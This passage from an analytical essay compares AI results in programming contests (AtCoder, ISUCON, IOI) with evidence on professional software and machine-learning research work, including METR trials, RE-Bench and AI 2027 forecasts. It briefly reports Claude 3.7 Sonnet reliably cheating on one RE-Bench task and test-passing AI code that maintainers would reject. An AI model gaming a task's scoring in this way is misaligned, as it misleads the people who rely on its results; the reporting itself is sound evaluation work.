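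Specialised training accounted for most of Nano-CC's contest ability, as it had for Nomos 1's on the Putnam. It raised Nano-CC's score on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 71.6%, almost level with Nemotron-3-Ultra, which had no such training but uses about 18 times as many parameters at a time. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply beyond contests, so the similar scores do not show that the two models are about equally good at software work.

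A model can also do worse than another on olympiad problems but better at repairing software. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning earned full marks on none of the IOI problems, while o3-mini did so on about 8% at its first try. But on the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% and o3-mini scored 49.3%.

A specialist system's win still matters to a forecaster, because general models may soon match it. OpenAI's o1-ioi relied on hand-built strategies to score 213 on the 2024 IOI. Within months, o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems under the same submission limit, without strategies designed for the contest. It also scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, so contest skill and software repair improved together in OpenAI's models.

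The first-try scores of general models are therefore a better guide to professional ability than Nvidia's 535.4. GLM-5.2's 66.0% on the 2025 IOI equals 396 points, about 42 short of gold. A general model that reached gold with one submission per problem would have to recognise a correct program without a judge's help, as programmers often must.

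## The AtCoder finals and everyday software work

The finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, come closer to engineering than the IOI does, because in half of the event, contestants spend many hours improving a solution with no known best answer. An OpenAI system came second in that format in July 2025 and won both formats a year later. AI did less well in studies of ordinary software work. In a randomised trial from early 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. In a later study, the people who run open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests. Both studies used older models than the one that won in 2026, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

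### Right answers and best attempts

In AtCoder's algorithm division, as on Codeforces, each problem has a right answer and a program must find it quickly enough. In the heuristic division, the best possible answer is too hard to find, so contestants compete to get closest to it (AtCoder, 2026). Planning a delivery route is a similar problem. A van can make 30 stops in about 2.7 × 10^32 orders, far too many to check, but a program that shortens the route by 3% is still useful.

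Heuristic contests resemble engineering because contestants have to decide which approach is promising and when to stop refining it. But the organisers score programs with a formula, so a contestant who has tested two programs knows which is better, while engineers often have to work that out for themselves.

### 2025: a narrow human win

The 2025 heuristic final took place in Tokyo on 16 July, with OpenAI as sponsor. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants had ten hours for one problem. They could resubmit without limit, at least five minutes apart.

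The Korean journalist 홍 (2026), in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, describes the task of sending robots on a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Contestants could add walls before the robots moved, and could move robots in groups or one at a time. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known online as Psyho, thought designing the groups, routes and walls together would take more than ten hours. He put the robots in a single group that followed a fixed route, improved the result by moving the walls, and moved the remaining robots individually at the end. He prefers simple methods because he can test and change them quickly, and loses less time if they are wrong.

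Dębiak won with about 1.81 trillion points, around 9.5% more than OpenAI's model, which came second with about 1.65 trillion, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The model, which heise describes as comparable to o3, ran for all ten hours without human help. It led for much of the contest, and Dębiak overtook it only near the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

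All the contestants used identical hardware from AtCoder, which put the submitted programs on equal terms but probably did not limit the computation OpenAI's model used to write them. The 9.5% margin is also hard to interpret, because a different scoring formula could have produced a gap of 2% or 50% between the same two programs. Dębiak warned against drawing firm conclusions from one contest. The safest reading is that the AI was already about as good as the best people at this kind of problem, and that a forecaster had little reason to expect the human lead to last.

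Another result supported that reading before the next finals. The Japanese company Sakana AI entered an agent in one of AtCoder's regular four-hour heuristic contests. The agent used about $1,300 of computation and finished ahead of all 804 human participants, with an algorithm that beat the solution the problem setters had intended.

### 2026: OpenAI's system wins both divisions

The table compares the 2025 final with the two finals of July 2026.

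| Final | Time | OpenAI's system | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, 2025 | 10 hours | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| Heuristic, 2026 | Two days | First | At least a few days' work behind, by Dębiak's guess |
| Algorithm, 2026 | 7 hours | 8,300 points out of 8,300 | 4,300 points |

The organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) also guarded against programs tuned to particular test cases by basing the final ranking on inputs that weren't used for the provisional scores. Dębiak said OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard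 to predict. Even as a guess, this is more useful to a forecaster than a margin in points, because it estimates the lead in human working time.

Dębiak, who competed in 2025, is not among the twelve people in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026). The top qualifier was missing too, since the twelve ranked second to thirteenth in the qualifying standings. If the lead really was worth several days, one stronger contestant would probably not have changed the result. The finalists were also a different population from the students at the IOI. One had discovered competitive programming at 26, while training for a new job.

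The algorithm final came the next day. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five. The runner-up's 4,300 points correspond to both 900-point problems and one 2,500-point problem. No person solved the 1,500-point problem or the other 2,500-point problem.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours the system had failed several times on both of the last two problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later in the contest. The failed attempts did it little harm, because the judge marked each program during the contest and time penalties only broke ties. Dębiak thought the AI was past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless. Such persistence matters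 in professional work because the first idea often fails.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more test-time compute. It had no internet access. OpenAI says it does not train such systems for individual contests, so this win is better evidence about general models than Nvidia's win at the IOI a month later. Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. A forecaster could not have told from public AtCoder results alone how recent the ability was.

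### ISUCON 2026: eight hours without a person

ISUCON, another Japanese contest, is even closer to everyday programming. Teams receive a working but slow web service and have eight hours to make it as fast as they can. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, by whywaita (2026), one of the problem setters, describes that year's service, a photo-sharing network with users in Asia, Europe and America. Every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds, so teams had to decide which data to keep in each region. A program simulated the users and awarded points for each action the service completed correctly. Faster responses brought in more simulated users, who could earn the team more points.

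The organisers did not restrict the use of AI. Before the contest, many people had reported that coding agents could quickly beat the winning scores from earlier years, and the organisers worried that the result would depend on who spent the most on agents. They tried to write a problem that needed human direction. Some of the necessary information was in server logs and stored data instead of the source code, and an agent without it was likely to optimise the wrong thing. They also left out a classic database fault, partly because agents would fix it immediately.

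An entry that ran without human direction won ISUCON 2026. *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026), a blog post that cites the winner's own account, reports that a former chief technology officer known as kawasy set up Anthropic's Claude Code to work alone for the full eight hours. kawasy had spent more than three months preparing the harness, testing it on past problems and writing new ones. The harness included a tool that used the score history and the remaining time to decide when to stop.

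Of the 856 registered teams, 662 completed at least one scored run, and many of them used AI agents too. The agent working alone therefore finished ahead of people directing agents. This is strong evidence that AI can now do a substantial day of engineering unattended when it has a score to improve. But the harness already reflected kawasy's judgement, and laiso thought the months of preparation mattered more than the autonomous run. The technical changes that decided the score, such as replacing the database with data held in memory, seemed fairly classic to laiso.

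Teams also had much more feedback than most programmers get. They made 37,568 scored runs in total, and teams that completed at least one averaged about 57, or one every eight or nine minutes. laiso was unsure whether the same approach would work for ordinary application development, where the goals are less clear.

### A trial with working developers

A contest also cannot show how much AI helps a developer who already knows a project well. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, describes a randomised trial it ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools, so the developers could not save AI for the tasks where it would help most.

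Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and afterwards believed AI had made them 20% faster. Outside experts had also predicted a speed-up. People expected too much practical benefit in METR's trial, whereas forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH in 2021.

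The trial ended about a month before OpenAI's model came second at AtCoder. The sixteen developers in the trial did not get the large gains that forecasters would have had good reason to expect for working programmers if they treated the contest as a measure of usefulness. The comparison is loose because the developers did not have OpenAI's contest system or ten hours of its computation for each task.

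Critics of the trial usually object that it tested the tools of early 2025, and that it tested people working with AI instead of AI working alone. The objection about dates is strong. Minaiev's remark shows how much a model can improve in six months, so a result from June 2025 is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The objection about people working with AI is only partly right. A slowdown may reflect time that developers spend prompting an AI and checking its work, and an AI might do the same task well alone. But somebody usually has to check code before a project can rely on it, so that time is a real drawback of using AI for professional work.

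### Why the second trial could not settle the question

METR tested the point about dates by starting a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

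METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction on AI use.

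If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving will be too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If she submits only two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, along with the other six, the measured saving will be 12.5%. If she submits only the other six, it will be zero.

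The time measurements also had problems. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but says the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated the speed-up at 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even though those in the first trial had misjudged its overall effect.

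This difficulty is likely to get worse as tools improve, because fewer professionals will agree to work without them, and those who do will be less typical. Contests will not have this problem as long as they ban human entrants from using AI, so evaluators may find it easier to keep measuring people on contest problems than on real work.

### Passing the tests and getting accepted

Evaluators can judge the code that an AI writes alone instead of measuring developers' time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often did what the task required but wasn't usable as it was, because it lacked tests, had formatting faults or was of poor general quality.

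A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, on which a model passes if its repair satisfies the project's automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The magazine LeadDev reports that the rejected share ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

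Maintainers are not perfectly consistent and sometimes reject good code from people, so METR mixed in human-written contributions and adjusted for how often the maintainers accepted those. For example, if they accepted 80% of the human contributions and 40% of the AI ones that passed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate for AI would be 40/80, or 50%. The finding that about half would fail already includes this adjustment.

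Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers usually write a test to check one specific change, so it may fail a different solution that works equally well. The benchmark can therefore reject some good code, as well as accept code that maintainers would reject. METR's result measures only the second kind of error.

According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the maintainers objected to poor code quality, changes that broke unrelated code and, in some cases, fixes that did not do their main job. Much of this criticism concerns requirements that are not in the task description. An AtCoder problem states everything a program must do, and the judge scores the program by the same rules. Someone who changes a mature project also has to follow its conventions, keep the code easy for others to modify and avoid breaking features not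 mentioned in the request. Experienced maintainers know these requirements but may never have written them down, and an error can go unnoticed for months.

Some of the gap should be easy to close. The agents in METR's study had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally do, and METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. A model can fix its formatting once someone points out the fault. A change based on a misunderstanding of what the project needs is harder to correct, and a maintainer who has to explain those needs may save little time.

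A forecaster can convert the gap between test pass rates and maintainers' acceptance rates into a delay. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of that work, or 30% of all tasks. If the odds of acceptance quadruple every year, the acceptance rate will reach 60% about 11 months later. But the summary on daily.dev also mentions weaker evidence that maintainers' judgements of AI code are improving more slowly than test scores. If so, the delay grows, and a forecaster who adds a fixed 11 months will predict expert-level software work too early.

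The models in the maintainer study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Evidence on newer models is more limited, but Hong's test of late-2026 models on Epoch AI's own work suggests the same conclusion.

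## RE-Bench: machine learning research against timed experts

METR's study of maintainers judged AI code by a professional standard but did not record how long people would have needed for the same work. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that METR published in November 2024, scores experts and models on one scale and compares them over different lengths of time. In 2024, experts outscored models over a full working day. By early 2026, the best model had a pass rate of 97%. Agents at OpenAI still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic considerably.

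### Scores from 61 experts

RE-Bench has seven tasks in research engineering, such as making a training script run faster. Each comes with working but poor starting code and a program that scores any solution on request. METR rescales the results so that the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

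Scores have no fixed maximum. If the starting code has an error of 5.0 and the reference solution has an error of 3.0, a solution with an error of 4.0 scores 0.5 and one with an error of 2.5 scores 1.25.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test and reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, about ten per task. Experts improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives median human scores of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. A score of 1 is therefore well above what a typical expert achieves in eight hours.

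### The lead depended on the time limit

Wijk and colleagues compared the experts with the best AI agents of 2024, giving both the same total number of hours per task. With two hours, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

An agent could split an eight-hour budget into several short runs and keep the best, while a 32-hour budget for experts meant the best of four eight-hour attempts. If each attempt has an independent 24% chance of matching the reference solution, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.76^4, or 67%. Part of the human lead at 32 hours therefore came from picking the best of several attempts, and the 32-hour result does not measure what one expert would achieve in four eight-hour days.

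The agents started faster because they tried more things. They ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for the experts. Much of their gain came from adjusting the initial settings, which soon stops helping. An expert who spends the first two hours reading the code may score almost nothing in that time but come away with a better idea of what to try next. A forecaster who saw only the two-hour result would have concluded in 2024 that models had overtaken experts at this work.

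### Scores since 2024

In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, counting the best of several runs, which was just below the median expert attempt. That figure covers five of the seven tasks, because Lifland and Jurkovic dropped one that a model could succeed at by luck and another that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, close to the survey forecast of 1.1. About one expert attempt in ten scores above 1.22, so the best system was then between a typical expert and a very good one.

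Later results use a different measure, the pass rate, which is the share of runs that reached a fixed mark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass rates calculated from METR's own test logs: 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. At 97%, RE-Bench is close to saturation as a pass-or-fail test, but the pass rate doesn't show how far above the mark the model scored.

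### MLE-bench and its Kaggle medals

OpenAI's MLE-bench takes its human baseline from past contests instead of hired experts. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) collected 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset, and checked whether an AI system's entry would have won a medal on the original leaderboard.

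The difficulty of winning a Kaggle medal depends on how many teams entered. Bronze goes to the top 10% in a contest with 2,000 teams, but to the top 40% in one with 200. The share of contests in which a system wins a medal therefore combines results judged by easier and harder standards.

The best system in the original study used OpenAI's o1-preview. It earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the evaluators counted the best of eight attempts. Each attempt lasted 24 hours, whereas Kaggle teams often work for weeks in their spare time, and nobody records their hours. Many winners also publish their methods, which may have been in a model's training data.

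RE-Bench compares models with only about ten human attempts per task, while MLE-bench compares them with thousands of people who worked under unknown conditions. But RE-Bench records the time, so it can show that the lead switches between models and people as the time increases from two hours to eight. Timed results are more useful for forecasting when AI will match professionals, because professional projects last much longer than either test.

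### Adding the gaps to a benchmark date

Lifland and Jurkovic used RE-Bench to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, as part of the work behind the scenario *AI 2027*. By their definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

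The forecasters' "benchmarks and gaps" method first estimates when RE-Bench will saturate. They set saturation at a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human would average in eight hours. Their fitted logistic curve, with a ceiling near 2.0, reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. The result from the end of 2025 fits that forecast. With a ceiling of 2.0, the ratio of the score to the distance left below the ceiling roughly tripled in about ten months, from 0.6/1.4 to 1.13/0.87. At the same rate, the score would reach 1.5 in August 2026.

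The second step is to list what a system that saturates RE-Bench would still lack, and to estimate how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. The gaps come in sequence, so each milestone includes all the earlier ones. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What the system must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
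|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Programs of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several programs that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
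| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum in months** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Counted from August 2026, these sums give dates of early 2030 for Lifland, spring 2029 for Jurkovic and late 2032 for FutureSearch. The full model gives earlier dates because it assumes that AI will speed up research in the meantime and that companies have better systems than they release.

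The sums are also less certain than they look. Lifland's estimate for feedback loops has an 80% range from 0.8 to 45 months. He used a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so the median is 6 months but the average is about 21. Adding the medians gives the median of the total only if all the gaps turn out large or small together. Otherwise the median of the total is usually higher.

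Lifland built the figure of 6 months from three guesses. He thought taking away repeated attempts and their scores would set a model back by 1 to 18 months. He guessed this covered 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, which means multiplying by 2 to 20. (The forecast prints 10 as the upper figure, but only 20 reproduces his result.) He also assumed that reaching the earlier milestones would already have closed all but 10% to 50% of the gap. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 4.2, 6.3 and 0.22, and their product is 6.

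Jurkovic also looked for data on how much later models reach the same success rate on less tidy tasks as on tidier ones. On METR's less tidy tasks of under an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time, a level models had passed on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On tasks of more than an hour, the delay was only 7 months. These figures come from few tasks, but they are a better basis for an estimate than intuition alone.

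### Criticisms and later dates

The most general criticism is that people are bad at listing what a job requires. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters have repeatedly discovered new gaps after AI closed the ones they had named. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, but that people had admittedly once made a similar mistake about chess. The row for other gaps is meant to cover this problem, but FutureSearch's figure for it is almost five times Jurkovic's, and there is little evidence for either.

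FutureSearch's higher total comes mostly from doubts about feedback and large programs. An engineer at an AI company has to satisfy many colleagues whose wishes are unclear and change, and no scoring program can check that. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* adds that METR's tasks compare models with competent people, while the forecast is about the best engineers at a leading laboratory.

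Another dispute is over how fast time horizons grow. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Jurkovic's median estimate of the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder was about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings longer. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the ten take 45 months and end in December 2028. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 29 months and end in August 2027.

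If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months, because 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45. The model would then predict infinitely long horizons by the end of 2028, however high the requirement was. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that accelerating growth became more likely only as horizons lengthened. He still thought such growth was plausible, because a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one.

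The May revision also accounted better for diminishing returns to research. It moved Lifland's median date under the benchmarks-and-gaps method from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% range from February 2026 to 2095. His median based only on extending time horizons moved from August 2027 to February 2029.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error in the model, which was supposed to raise the speed-up from AI gradually. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, it used 3.06 instead of 1.87. The error had made the median forecast about nine months too early. They also warned that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

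They have since replaced the model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, a milestone two years away in the scenario would take 27 to 34 months. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than the 2021 forecasters underestimated it on MATH.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The largest gap for both Lifland and Jurkovic is the time horizon, which METR measures separately. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on each task, then had models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which a model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises:

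*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's data the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which implies a *k* of 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours and a 12% chance of completing a task that takes people 120 hours.

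An error in the human times therefore causes a proportional error in the horizon. If people need half as long as METR thinks, the true horizon is half as long too. This matters most for the longest tasks, where METR often has to guess how long people would take because few experts will spend weeks on a test.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how the time-horizon measure began to lose precision. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra, who works at METR, already considered the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is equivalent to about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

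In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizon measure in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has far longer tasks, some open-ended, and exponential growth continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

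The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails for short tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI hardly rises. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who fit a trend to models whose horizons were rising through this range will expect later progress too soon.

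### Research tasks at OpenAI

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the team behind *AI 2027* called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that allow a rough comparison with real research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its researchers use agents, how they spend their time, and what they produce. The most relevant figures for a forecaster are the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports by task length.

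| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 |

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single horizon for "AI research" would not show this difference.

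Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a very large gap between METR's tasks and real research. Naam calculates that 80% success horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's, and that those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, real research would be about 20 months behind METR's tasks. Naam argues that the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

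Judging by OpenAI's own percentages, the answer seems to depend on the success rate a forecaster chooses. Fitting a straight line in log-odds to the results at the two task lengths gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The agents improved a great deal on long tasks but did not become dependable on short ones, so the same lines give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and only 16 minutes in October.

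These horizons are rough estimates, since each line passes through only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. But the pattern is plausible, and it matters for professional work. A researcher can give an agent a task it has a 50% chance of completing if failures are obvious and do little harm, but she needs a much more reliable agent if she has to check every result closely.

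The success rate may also understate progress, because OpenAI's researchers choose the agents' tasks and probably assign harder ones as the agents improve. The human times are estimates, not measurements like those in RE-Bench. OpenAI also graded its own agents on private work, so outsiders cannot regrade it.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR took a different approach at Anthropic, asking whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

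The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

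METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. How much of the acceleration AI caused is much less certain, and METR thought other factors had probably influenced it in late 2025.

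Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The conclusion about bottlenecks therefore gives outside forecasters mostly evidence of what METR's staff believe.

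Their belief still carries some weight, because the evidence seems to have changed their minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

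The speed-up appears to have come earlier than Lifland and Jurkovic predicted in their benchmarks and gaps forecast. They thought that when a public model first saturated RE-Bench, AI would be making algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. They treated algorithms as half of all progress, so the overall gain would be at most about 30%. METR's central estimate implies a gain of about 70% from AI, although its lowest figure of 1.1 would imply only 8%. The comparison is loose because METR measured benchmark scores, not algorithms, but it suggests that agents can speed up research a lot while still failing at many research tasks, since researchers can use the successes and discard the rest.

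### Research without an automatic score

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which developers can most easily train models. Models did worse in its tests of other work. In June METR saw Claude Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. In November METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks a computer can check, but probably could not fully automate AI research.

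In the November update to its task suite, METR tested research judgement directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasters therefore still have no good measurement to replace the guesses of 3 to 18 months for the feedback gap.

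## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In mathematics, AI systems went from contest medals to unpublished research problems within months. In software, OpenAI's o3 reached the top 200 on Codeforces in December 2024, but two years later it is still unclear whether any model works at a professional standard. The table compares seven of the eight cases. The eighth, First Proof, had no human test-takers, so it has no row of its own, and its February 2026 round is used as the research result in the mathematics rows.

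| Case | Human baseline | Forecast | AI matched the baseline | First comparable research or professional result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90%, an IMO gold medallist | 52% by 2025 | By the start of 2025 | First Proof, February 2026 | 13 or more |
| IMO | Gold threshold | 2.3% to 16% chance by 2025 | July 2025 | First Proof, February 2026 | 7 |
| Putnam | Best entrants | 2033 or earlier | December 2025 | First Proof, February 2026 | 2 |
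| FrontierMath | 30% to 50%, estimated for teams | 40% at the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | First Proof, February 2026 | 2 |
| Codeforces | Top 200 active contestants | December 2030, from a line through AlphaCode and o1 | December 2024 | None by November 2026 | 23 or more |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Best finalist | Organisers expected the 2026 problem to favour people | July 2026 | None by November 2026 | 4 or more |
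| RE-Bench | 0.66, median expert in eight hours | 1.1 at the end of 2025 | During 2025 | Half of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, not reached by October 2026 | 10 or more |

The four mathematics lags seem to shrink from over a year to two months only because they all end on the same date. First Proof did not exist before February 2026, so nobody knows whether models from late 2025 could have solved some of its problems. An average of the four lags would therefore mean little.

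The software lags depend on what counts as professional work. The table counts only work that an employer or a project's maintainers would accept, and there is little evidence on the newest models. The Codeforces lag would be under two years if the table included the ISUCON win, in which an agent did a day's engineering on its own. The RE-Bench lag would be close to zero if it were based on METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's research since October 2025.

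### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath come from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. About a third of the respondents to each question also gave a valid 80% interval. The table gives the results Epoch AI recorded.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
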